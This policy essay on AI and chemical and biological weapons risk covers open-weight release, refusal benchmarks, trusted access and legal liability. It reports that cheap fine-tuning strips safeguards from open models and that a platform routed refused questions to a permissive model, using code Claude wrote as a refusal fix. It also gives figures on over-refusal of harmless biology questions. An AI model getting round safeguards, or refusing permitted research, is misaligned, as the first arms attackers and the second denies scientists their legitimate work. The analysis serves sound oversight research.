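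Supporters of open release make broader economic and political arguments. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) calls open release essential to US leadership in technology, economic growth and national security. Users with their own copy of the weights also cannot suddenly lose access to the model, as Claude Fable 5's customers did for almost three weeks in June 2026.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting the release of weights would not achieve its purpose. Researchers have also removed the safeguards from a closed model, through a service that let customers customise it. Such services do carry this risk, but their operators can inspect the customer's data, test the modified model and shut it down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that the same attack is far cheaper when the weights are public, and cannot be reversed.

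For CBRN, the most important argument is that another open model adds little risk when similar ones already exist. In 2024, a review by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but it advised the government to prepare to act as capabilities grew.

### The argument against release

Opponents reply that a mistake about an open model is permanent. If testers find a serious weakness after release, the developer can publish a safer version, but an attacker has no reason to switch to it. The case for caution before release is therefore stronger for an open model than for a closed one with the same test results.

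The harm can also fall on people who had no say in releasing the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* calls misuse of open models a matter of shared international interest, because the files and the risks both cross borders easily. A country with strict rules for its own developers is still exposed to models published elsewhere.

Each release also raises the baseline for the next. In 2025 OpenAI compared gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. By November 2026 Reflection AI had used gpt-oss, among other models, to show that Beam added little.

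### Whether every developer can disclaim responsibility

In the example of the four successive models, each developer can truthfully say that its own contribution is small, even though the expected number of attacks rises fivefold overall. A rule that allows any release that is only slightly ahead of the best open model would permit every one of these steps.

The problem can also arise without gradual progress. If two companies publish equally dangerous models in the same week, each can correctly say that withholding its own model would have changed nothing. Both models have a marginal risk of zero, although the public would have been safe if neither had been released. Marginal risk measures the effect of one company's decision while everyone else's stay fixed, so adding up the marginal risks does not give the total risk.

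Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their own reasoning could miss a gradual rise in risk, with a series of releases pushing open models to "High" or "Critical" without any obvious jump. They therefore warned developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. OpenAI's first question covers absolute risk, because the "High" level has a fixed baseline. Reflection AI's "Limited" rating has no fixed baseline, since it compares Beam with whatever open models exist.

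*Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy based on the EU's code of practice for AI developers, also uses a moving baseline. It requires a company to protect its unreleased weights unless the model is less capable than some open-weight model. This makes sense for a single company, since a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than a free download. But each stronger open release exempts more models from the requirement.

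The marginal-risk argument is still right that once a dangerous model is freely available, withholding an equivalent does little to protect anyone and denies researchers a useful tool. Developers can use this defence only if their models are equivalent to one already freely available, so it does not cover the first developer to release an open model above a fixed danger level.

Benchmark scores alone cannot show whether a new model adds risk beyond the models its developer cites as a baseline. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that models with the same score may differ in how easy they are to run or retrain, and in how often they invent facts. Reflection AI advertises that Beam needs a third to a quarter of the computing power of many models in its class. This helps honest users, but it could also let more people run a capable model, which a comparison of test scores would miss. A later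 developer should report what its model costs to run and how it performs after retraining, and compare both with the baseline models.

### What hosts and downstream developers can still do

Publishing the weights ends the developer's control, but many users still reach the model through another company. Hadley notes that people can run open models on their own machines or through an inference provider, a company that runs the model for them in the cloud. The provider can see the traffic, so it can use nearly all the runtime controls that the developer of a closed model uses, including classifiers, account monitoring and bans.

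These providers have some influence because the largest open models are so big. Beam's weights would need about 250 gigabytes of memory even at four bits per parameter, more than almost any personal computer has. An attacker who wants to run one of these models will usually need to rent computing power or pay a provider. This barrier is lower for small models, and it matters less as they improve.

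Not all providers use the controls available to them. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested the model on two services. Moonshot AI's own service had an active filter, but another company ran the official weights without one. A user who found Moonshot's service too strict could switch to the other.

Lack of software is a poor reason for a host not to screen for misuse. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* announced free safety classifiers that any host can run. McKay explains in *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* that they apply whatever written rules the host gives them. OpenAI recommends them where a well-explained judgement matters more than speed, so they would suit the second stage of a screening system. A small host would still need specialists' help to write good rules about weapons.

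Platforms that distribute weights don't see how people use a model after downloading it, but the terms of service that NIST recommends would let them remove models and datasets made for weapons work. Models with their refusals removed are harder to judge because safety researchers use them too, but platforms could limit the most capable ones to users they have vetted. These steps would make dangerous versions harder to find, but copies would remain elsewhere.

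Cloud companies could in theory notice a customer retraining a model for harmful purposes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* mentions proposals to log training runs and cap the computing power available to unlogged ones. These measures might catch a large project like OpenAI's worst-case test. They would probably miss an $80 retraining job, which looks like thousands of ordinary ones. A cloud company would have to inspect customers' data to tell the difference.

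A company that adapts an open model may weaken the model's safeguards without noticing, because standard tests often miss the change, according to research that CFG cites. A software firm that retrains an open model for laboratory work should therefore repeat the refusal tests on the finished version. It should also add its own classifiers, because no developer is screening the traffic. The firm takes on much of the developer's role, and under EU law a large enough modification can make the firm the model's provider.

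None of these companies can stop an attacker who already has the weights and suitable hardware. The developer's choices before release are the last controls on the model that attacker uses, and any further protection has to come from outside the model. The Singapore Consensus also calls for tools to trace harmful models to their origin, which could help investigators but would seldom prevent an attack.

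### Staged and tiered release

A developer can release a model in stages. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* distinguishes internal, limited, controlled, closed and open release. A developer could begin with a few testers, then offer the model through a service it controls, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming emerges. Publishing the weights is the only one of these steps that it cannot reverse.

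CFG wants how openly developers release a model to depend on its demonstrated safety, with government AI institutes setting thresholds and test methods. A developer would have to make a structured argument, backed by evidence, that opening the model was safe enough. Developers could release a weak model openly straight away, but would have to keep one that gave real help with weapons behind runtime controls.

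The time between a model's launch and the release of its weights limits which tests can be finished before release. Moonshot AI planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within 11 days of making the model available. That gave government testers time for a preliminary assessment of hacking, but the Active Site laboratory trial needed about eight weeks of sessions, not counting recruitment and analysis. Developers could shorten the wait for weights by giving testers access before the public launch.

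A developer may also be able to release only part of a model. Maiwald and colleagues describe research on training methods that confine hazardous knowledge to a small set of parameters, which the developer can remove before release. Like the two versions of a model that Rathi and Radford propose, this would preserve many of the benefits of openness, but only if the removed knowledge is hard to restore. Researchers have so far tested the approach on language models of up to about 5 billion parameters, roughly a hundredth of Beam's size.

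Competition is the main obstacle to all these plans. A company that waits months may lose users to one that publishes at once, and the public gains little from the delay if the faster company's model is just as capable. Shared thresholds would reduce that pressure, but they would have to bind developers in China as well as in Europe and the United States, since developers in all three publish weights.

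## Who can tell weapons work from legitimate research

A developer that keeps its weights private still has to decide whom its model should help, and with what. Every safeguard depends on separating weapons work from legitimate science, but the four views on prevention differ on whom to trust with this: experts who choose what to leave out of the training data, operators who can read the conversations, deployers who know their customers, or suppliers who see the orders and laboratory safety officers who see the work.

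Mistakes also affect different people. If experts make a data filter too broad, every user of the model loses the knowledge it removes. A classifier that wrongly flags a question denies one scientist an answer, and a supplier who wrongly suspects a customer delays one order. If any of these checks lets too much through, the public bears the risk.

### NIST's three profiles

Some of these judgements are easier if a company sorts tasks before judging people. In the chemical and biological appendix to AI 800-1, NIST gives each category of task one of three profiles and suggests how tightly to control access.

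| Profile | Task categories | Suggested access |
|---|---|---|
| Predominantly harmful: very limited legitimate uses | Weaponising or spreading an agent; getting round biosecurity controls | Highly restricted, with strong security and continuous monitoring |
| High-impact dual-use: significant legitimate uses but serious potential for harm | Laboratory assistance; laboratory automation; acquiring or making agents; designing agents or testing them on a computer | Checks on identity and institutional affiliation, with enhanced monitoring |
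| Mixed dual-use: many legitimate uses and some potential for misuse | Bringing scientific knowledge together, as in literature reviews and experiment planning | Basic identity check and monitoring |

An operator hardly needs to know who is asking for help with a predominantly harmful task. For example, NIST sees no legitimate use for help in getting round biosecurity controls, except to test models and other systems. But four of the seven categories are high-impact dual-use, and they include almost everything a laboratory assistant does. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may need help with the same task, so NIST suggests checking the institution behind the user.

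NIST offers the table as an example and adds that mapping capabilities onto the steps of a particular threat may be more useful, since a routine task matters more when an attacker can't do it without help. But NIST also advises care in sharing detailed threat scenarios, so a small deployer may never see the mapping it needs.

### How 52 models handled the boundary

SecureBio has tested where models draw the line in practice. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, had 15 specialists with doctorates write 542 prompts, and kept only those that the reviewers agreed on after three rounds. The prompts fall into three tiers:

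- 249 concern the most dangerous subjects, such as evading DNA screening, and a model should refuse them for all general users.
- 149 concern dual-use research that a model should discuss only with verified scientists.
- 144 are harmless, and a model should answer them for everyone. Many are deliberately close to the boundary, such as general questions about virology or biosafety.

The researchers put every prompt ten times to each of 52 models from ten developers, as an unverified user would. For each developer, the table shows the model that refused the largest share of the 398 prompts in the upper two tiers. Some of these models are no longer current.

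| Developer | Model | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 95–98% |
| OpenAI | o3-pro | 76.1% | 95–98% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Flash | 54.3% | About 98% or more |
| Z.ai | GLM 5.2 | 33.4% | About 98% or more |
| Alibaba | Best Qwen model | 30–33% | About 98% or more |
| DeepSeek, Meta and Moonshot AI | Best model from each | Under 30% | 95% or more |
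| Mistral | Best model | 10.2% | About 98% or more |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused nearly a quarter of the harmless prompts. Its mistakes clustered near the boundary, and Anthropic's models were more likely than others to decline conceptual questions as well as practical ones. But a model can become stricter with hazardous prompts and still answer most of the harmless ones it answered before. When Marshall and colleagues repeated the test in July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of the hazardous prompts, up from 45.5% in its first run, and answered nearly as many harmless ones. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 became more permissive with hazardous prompts, by 15 and 12 percentage points.

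These scores measure whether a model supplied what the user asked for, not whether the answer was correct. They also depend on what the specialists consider dangerous. SecureBio campaigns for identity checks on users of advanced biological models, and biologists who dislike such checks might put some prompts in a lower tier.

The most permissive model, DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts, which limits what one strict company can achieve alone.

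SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (November 12, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the 144 harmless prompts on October 29 and 56.7% on November 5, while still refusing about 99% of the hazardous ones. A biologist whose question Claude refused in October might have received an answer to the same question a week later. Over roughly the same month, Grok 4.7's refusal rate on hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80%.

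SecureBio attributes both changes to the companies' filters rather than the models. Developers describe their safeguards in detail at launch, but these descriptions can be out of date within weeks. A deployer that chose a model for its launch scores would need to repeat the test or ask the developer for notice of changes.

### What over-blocking costs researchers

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it chose to block many legitimate questions. It passed almost all biology questions to a less capable model, Opus 5, including those from people asking about their symptoms or laboratory results. The company reasoned that refining the classifier first would have delayed Fable for everyone by weeks or months.

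In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's own tests. Most of the benefit went to patients, students and doctors. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The blocked fields produce vaccines, antidotes and new medicines. Researchers developed the blood-pressure drug captopril, for instance, by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and someone making a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen it protects against.

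A scientist whose request is diverted still gets an answer from Opus 5, so the loss is the difference between the two models. That difference is hard to value. Anthropic counted diversions, but one diversion might delay a student by a few minutes while another leads a drug company to miss a promising molecule. OpenAI has not quantified the loss either, though its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

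Over-blocking can also make the public less safe. A virologist who keeps getting refusals has a reason to switch to a permissive model, which may not be monitored for misuse. Anthropic found a business built on demand for permissive models.

### Five cases from Anthropic's September 2026 report

On September 10, 2026, Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used Claude for biology that could support weapons development. It believed it was the first private company to disclose such evidence. Anthropic did not name the people, institutions or countries, and stressed that it was not accusing the scientists of intending harm.

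The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. They appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. If Claude would refuse a question, the platform's developer sent it to a competitor's more permissive model instead. Claude had written much of the code that routed these questions, because the developer described it as a fix for excessive refusals.

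Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and informed governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator was back within days. The virus research also continued, and Anthropic inferred that it had gone beyond a proposal because Claude had helped edit some of its results.

In the second case, a researcher, also in an unsupported country, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such research can help health agencies recognise a dangerous strain early, but it can also show how to create one. The researcher seemed to belong to a credible institution. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this subject on its stronger models, so the researcher used two weaker ones, which gave mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis. The company judged that the uplift was limited and the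 project was at a very early stage, although the research group probably had physical samples of the virus.

In the other three cases the classifiers stopped little or nothing:

- A customer of a reseller used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. It proposed research on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen that ability.
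- A researcher with state support compiled a catalogue of venom molecules and a system for improving them. The goal was new painkillers and antidepressants, but some of the molecules act on targets that cause paralysis.
- Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme, with mostly medical aims, and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

Anthropic had designed the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons, so they let through new research by trained scientists. The company could establish what these people were working on, roughly where they were, and that they or their suppliers had hidden their location, but not why they were doing the research. It said it banned the users in the two toxin cases because they were in unsupported countries. Anthropic could check location, and banning users on that basis meant it did not have to prove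 their purpose.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential.

### Whether anyone can check the claims

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that it was "not possible to determine" whether the research had any connection to a state weapons programme. The pathogens all circulate somewhere and threaten public health, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. Military involvement is also weak evidence, because the US military studies infectious diseases to protect its troops. To judge the research's purpose, Koblentz would look at each scientist's publications, the institution and its funding, and any other evidence that the country has a weapons programme.

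Outsiders can't do any of that while the names are secret. Anthropic has a fair reason to withhold them, because publishing them could endanger people who may have done nothing wrong. But readers then have to trust how the company selected and described the cases.

The scientists' secrecy is ambiguous too. Koblentz said that hiding one's work can indicate a weapons programme but can also mean that a scientist wants the best tools available. An AI and biosecurity expert, whom Gounder does not name, thought the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers bypassing regional blocks to get the help that American and European colleagues already have.

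Anthropic and its sceptics disagree less than they first appear to. The company presented the cases as evidence that scientists linked to "state actors of concern" evade its controls to do dual-use research. It did not claim the cases showed that Claude is helping to create an imminent threat. Its account supports the claim about evasion fairly well, but not the stronger conclusion that Anthropic uncovered a bioweapons programme. A government could find out more, because it can compare the confidential names with its own intelligence.

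### How trusted access works

Anthropic concluded from the cases that no classifier can both help legitimate researchers and prevent weapons work when the same technical question could serve either purpose. It argued that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards. Scientists whom Anthropic has approved through its Life Sciences Verification Program can use Mythos, as well as Opus and Sonnet models, with safeguards that are more permissive for biology. Much therefore depends on the vetting, because if Anthropic approves the wrong person, the product has few other barriers to keep that person from the restricted knowledge.

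OpenAI vets organisations more than individuals, and has two levels of access. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers OpenAI's mainline models. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and describe research that fits their institution's mission. OpenAI then allows only the uses in the approved application, which may include vaccine development, diagnostics and supervised teaching.

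The stronger level is for GPT-Rosalind, a model that OpenAI built for the life sciences. To get access, an organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and limit the model to approved users in a secure environment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. At launch OpenAI accepted only business customers in the United States. *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* lists the drug companies Amgen and Moderna among the customers OpenAI was working with. OpenAI later extended access to government and allied teams with approved missions in public health or biodefence, according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. OpenAI does the vetting in each case, and a member of its team reviews every request for GPT-Rosalind, according to its *Request access*.

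Oversight by the customer's institution replaces some of the blocked answers. Under the terms for its mainline models, OpenAI expects customers to have:

- channels for reporting misconduct
- controls on insiders, such as regular reviews of who has access and background checks where appropriate
- a named person who monitors how staff use the programme

The customer must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. Anthropic also wants providers to keep records of conversations. These measures mostly detect misuse after it has happened, so trusted access works best alongside filters that apply to everyone. In BioTIER's scheme, verified scientists can discuss subjects in the middle tier, but not the most dangerous ones. Those are open only to specialists who pass further vetting to test safeguards.

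### Whom vetting would stop or exclude

Vetting is good at stopping an attacker who has no laboratory, employer or scientific record, but much weaker against a scientist who intends harm. The Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters worked at the kind of institution that vetting programmes approve.

State programmes are harder still, because applicants may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation. Most of its thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. If an AI company had asked what their work was for, they could have answered honestly but wrongly. The scientists in Anthropic's five cases might likewise have passed an employment check and failed only because of their country.

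Vetting by institution and country also excludes many honest people. A student, an independent researcher or the founder of a new company may have no safety officer and no institution to vouch for them. Scientists in unsupported countries cannot qualify however harmless their work is, which gives them the motive the unnamed expert described for using a reseller. A programme that approves only large Western institutions will have few scandals, but much of the harm from over-blocking will remain.

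### Whether a private company should decide

The case for leaving the decision to developers is mostly practical. They already monitor and control the accounts, and nobody else is doing the job. Anthropic points out that AI companies now have evidence about possible threats that governments lack. In the chikungunya case, it identified a pattern of activity and warned the authorities, though no law required it to look.

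But an AI company has its own interests in who gets approved. It earns money from the scientists it accepts and risks a scandal with each mistake. It may also compete with them. Anthropic has set up its own biology laboratory as it expands its drug work, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026). There is no evidence that Anthropic has turned down an applicant for commercial reasons, but a drug company might hesitate to describe an unpublished project to a possible rival in order to get access.

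An applicant also has little protection against a bad decision. OpenAI can suspend or end access in its "sole discretion", without a refund, and the terms of its biology programme include no right of appeal. Each company sets its own standard, so one may accept a scientist whom another rejects. An attacker rejected by one company can try another, which may never learn of the rejection.

SecureBio wants to replace this patchwork with a national standard that would withhold advanced biological abilities from unverified users by default. But government control can also be crude. When the Commerce Department intervened over Fable's hacking abilities in June, it told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals. That test would exclude a trusted foreign cancer researcher and admit a dangerous American. Officials also have their own reasons to favour some research, particularly when their armed forces fund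 it.

Telling weapons work from legitimate research involves several questions, which different organisations are equipped to answer. A university or drug company can confirm that someone works there and that a safety committee has approved the project. Intelligence agencies are better placed to judge whether an institution belongs to a weapons programme. They could warn AI companies without revealing the evidence, much as the US nuclear agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs. The AI company would still watch for behaviour that doesn't match the approved project.

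Governments already do some of this vetting. In the United States, people who work with the pathogens and toxins on a federal list must pass a security check. That check could count towards trusted access, although it wouldn't cover biologists who work only on computers. NIST suggests that AI companies cooperate with the repositories that distribute pathogen samples, which also have to verify researchers' credentials and intentions. NIST also raises the idea of signed digital certificates that would show a DNA supplier where a design came from and what the user intends to do with it. A scientist could then prove they are legitimate once, instead of separately to every AI company and supplier.

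A shared credential would make each mistake more serious, because a fraud who obtained one could use it to access every advanced model, and a scientist wrongly refused one would lose access to them all. The issuer should therefore give reasons for each refusal, let an independent panel of biologists and security specialists hear appeals within a few weeks, and publish how many applicants it turns down. Companies could adopt these rules for their own programmes without waiting for a law.

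## Who answers when the controls fail

A scientist who passes every check can still misuse a model. If an attack follows, prosecutors will charge the attacker, and victims and regulators will want to know which companies should have stopped it.

### Control, knowledge and cost

People usually assign responsibility to whoever controls the risk, such as the company that can close an account; to whoever knows of the danger or, in the usual legal version, should have known; or to whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this last party the "cheapest cost avoider" in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970).

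The principles often assign responsibility to the same company. Before release, only the developer can test a model without its safeguards. It also knows the most about the results, and one set of tests costs far less than having every customer repeat them. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) similarly argue that a developer can block prohibited content more reliably than each firm that builds on the model.

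Once the model is in use, the principles can conflict. The cloud company may have control but not know about the misuse, while a colleague who suspects the user has no control over the model. A DNA supplier may have neither knowledge nor control, yet be able to stop the attack at the lowest cost by refusing an order.

Each principle also works badly alone. If only actual knowledge counts, a firm benefits from not reading its alerts. If only control counts, a developer is to blame even for a disguised request that no classifier could have recognised. If only cost counts, a company that profits from a risk can leave the work to others who gain nothing from it. Gardhouse and colleagues note that American software companies have sometimes passed risk management on to their users, which works badly when users lack practical control.

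### When each party can blame another

In the opening case, the developer can say the software firm should have checked its customer. The firm can reply that the model should have refused. The cloud company can say it only ran the machines, and all three can point out that the attacker chose to attack. All of these claims may be true. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials in 1980, called this the problem of many hands.

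AI agents make the problem worse because the danger may come from a combination of model, tools and setting that no single company designed. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that requiring developers to disclose information to the other parties does not solve the problem.

A better approach is to give each party a specific duty and hold it to that duty whatever the others did. The developer would answer for its tests, the cloud company for keeping the classifiers on, and the software firm for checking its customers. A regulator could then act on a breach without first proving who was most to blame for an attack.

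### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act assigns its main duties on CBRN risk to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model is presumed to belong to this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must test these models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

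Most of the detail on weapons is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can choose to follow to meet these duties. CBRN is one of four risks that every such provider must assess under the code. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the provider must test the model with the tools it may have in use, involve independent evaluators, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must restrict the model or not deploy it. The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as ten days for an incident involving a death.

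The AI Act defines "deployer" more narrowly than most of the industry does. The software firm that sells the laboratory assistant is a "provider" of an AI system, and the laboratory that uses it is the deployer. Most of their duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as some used in courts or education, and a laboratory assistant would not normally count as one. A recent amendment also postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The Act therefore imposes very few duties concerning CBRN risk on the two organisations that know the user best.

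Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that retrains someone else's model can become the provider of the new version if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model at the 10²⁵ threshold, a third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Removing most of Kimi K2.5's refusals took less than $500 of computing. At $2 an hour for a chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, $500 buys about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a ten-thousandth of that third. The rule therefore does not cover cheap modifications that can make a model dangerous.

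If a company changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, that company becomes the system's provider. The original provider must then supply documents, disclose known limitations and give access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use.

Specialised biological models may fall outside the Act's model rules altogether. The guidelines' working definition of a general-purpose model requires more than 10²³ training operations and the ability to generate language, images or video, which a protein-design model may lack. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law for Now* argues that this contradicts the Act, whose criteria for systemic risk mention models that work with biological sequences. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi,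 Griffith and colleagues (2026) examined a leading protein model, found the Act's wording ambiguous and concluded that it would be desirable for providers of such models to have these duties.

### GovAI's findings on EU oversight

Even for models that the Act clearly covers, the EU's AI Office may struggle to judge whether a provider has done enough. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published on October 19, 2026, identifies three problems:

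- Companies use different methods, baselines and formats, so their biological risk evaluations are hard to compare.
- Evaluations concentrate on the standard public release and pay less consistent attention to other arrangements, such as trusted access.
- The AI Office has little view of how companies monitor, escalate and respond to warning signs, either before or after release.

GovAI makes nine recommendations and prioritizes five areas. It says companies should evaluate the biological risks of trusted access and set up processes for monitoring, escalation and incident reporting after release. They should also report how well their safeguards withstand biological misuse, tie each capability threshold to a named response, and report uplift in a standard format.

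The named responses would help most to establish who was responsible after a failure. If a company has promised to use a particular classifier and access check at a threshold, the AI Office can find out whether they were running, whereas almost any change will satisfy a promise only to "strengthen safeguards" at that point. Some of the recommendations would need new guidance from the Office or a revised code.

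SecureBio (2026) reports that it and GovAI belong to a consortium that the AI Office hired to monitor how AI might widen access to CBRN threats. The work gives GovAI practical knowledge of EU oversight, but GovAI could also gain if the Office commissions more evaluation.

### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for "frontier developers", companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model.

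| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Time to report if the incident puts lives in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
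| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define catastrophic risk in nearly identical terms. For weapons, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, by giving "expert-level assistance in the creation or release of" a CBRN weapon.

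The definition excludes information that anyone could find in a substantially similar form without an AI model. AI companies have often defended their chatbots' answers as public information, so a developer would probably invoke this exclusion. Regulators could reply that a model that collects scattered facts, corrects them and fits them to one person's project has produced something that was not public in that form.

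Under these laws, a weapons case becomes a reportable "critical safety incident" only when harm results, so a developer that catches a customer planning an attack does not have to report it. Even the 24-hour rule applies only after such an incident has occurred. Anthropic warned governments voluntarily in the chikungunya case, which probably would not have required a report under any of the three laws.

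The laws also let developers set their own standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes California's law for not requiring developers to reduce the risks they find. A developer must describe its safeguards and follow its own framework, but it can reduce its legal obligations by promising less. Illinois goes furthest in checking compliance. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the Illinois law the first state law to require independent safety audits, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.

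Penalties are small for companies of this size. New York's maximum penalties were originally ten times as high as they are now, at $10 million and then $30 million for repeat violations, but the state cut them to bring them closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, a $1 million penalty is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's maximum would be $300 million, or 3%.

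Only the state's attorney general can seek these penalties. New York and Illinois rule out private lawsuits based on violations of their laws, but all three states leave victims' other legal rights intact. New York also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible. None of the laws covers the cloud company or the software firm in the opening case unless it has trained a frontier model itself.

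### The federal dispute

Congress has not yet passed a comparable national law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Another draft, the Great American AI Act, would for three years override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

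Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the second draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thinks it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrows the override. The override matters more for prevention than for compensation. Ordinary negligence law isn't specific to AI and would probably survive, but the framework, audit and reporting duties in the three state laws are much more likely to be overridden.

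The White House asked Congress in March 2026 to override burdensome state AI laws. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) thinks a federal override is more practical than suing, since each lawsuit can challenge only one law. But in 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a moratorium on such laws. The Congress taking office in January 2027 is more supportive of regulation, but a strict bill would have to survive a presidential veto (Londono, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*).

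### What victims would have to prove in a negligence case

These penalties are so small that a lawsuit could be a much greater threat to a company. A victim who sues for negligence in the United States has to show that the company owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the injury.

No court is known to have ruled on a CBRN attack involving AI, but cases about shootings raise the issue of duty. On February 10, 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence, and its staff discussed telling the police but decided not to, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). She was still using ChatGPT that autumn. Victims and relatives accuse the company of negligence and of aiding the attacker.

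OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. It denies having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It also says ChatGPT refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times. The psychotherapist's duty would be hard to apply to biological weapons, because someone planning to start an epidemic threatens everyone and may not name a particular victim.

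A claim that a model gave dangerous help differs from a claim that its developer failed to warn. Courts usually hesitate to make people protect strangers from a third party, but anyone who supplies something dangerous has to take reasonable care. Lawyers for victims of a CBRN attack would therefore focus on the model's answers. The lawsuit described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* does this by alleging that ChatGPT wrote a "personalized plan" for a killing.

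Courts sometimes decide what care is reasonable by using a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, which requires a precaution if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. In the earlier invented example, a safeguard prevented 0.036 successful attacks a year. If each attack killed 100 people and a court valued each life at $10 million, the expected benefit would be $36 million a year. A developer that refused to spend $5 million on that safeguard would be negligent by this test. Juries seldom calculate so exactly, and the estimates could be many times too high or too low.

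Causation is harder to prove. The victim must usually show that the attack would probably not have succeeded without the model. In the same example, the model raised successful attacks from 0.01 to 0.05 a year. If every attacker used it, four out of five successful attacks would not have succeeded without it, which is enough for a civil case. If the rate without the model had been 0.04, that would be true of only one in five, and the victim would lose.

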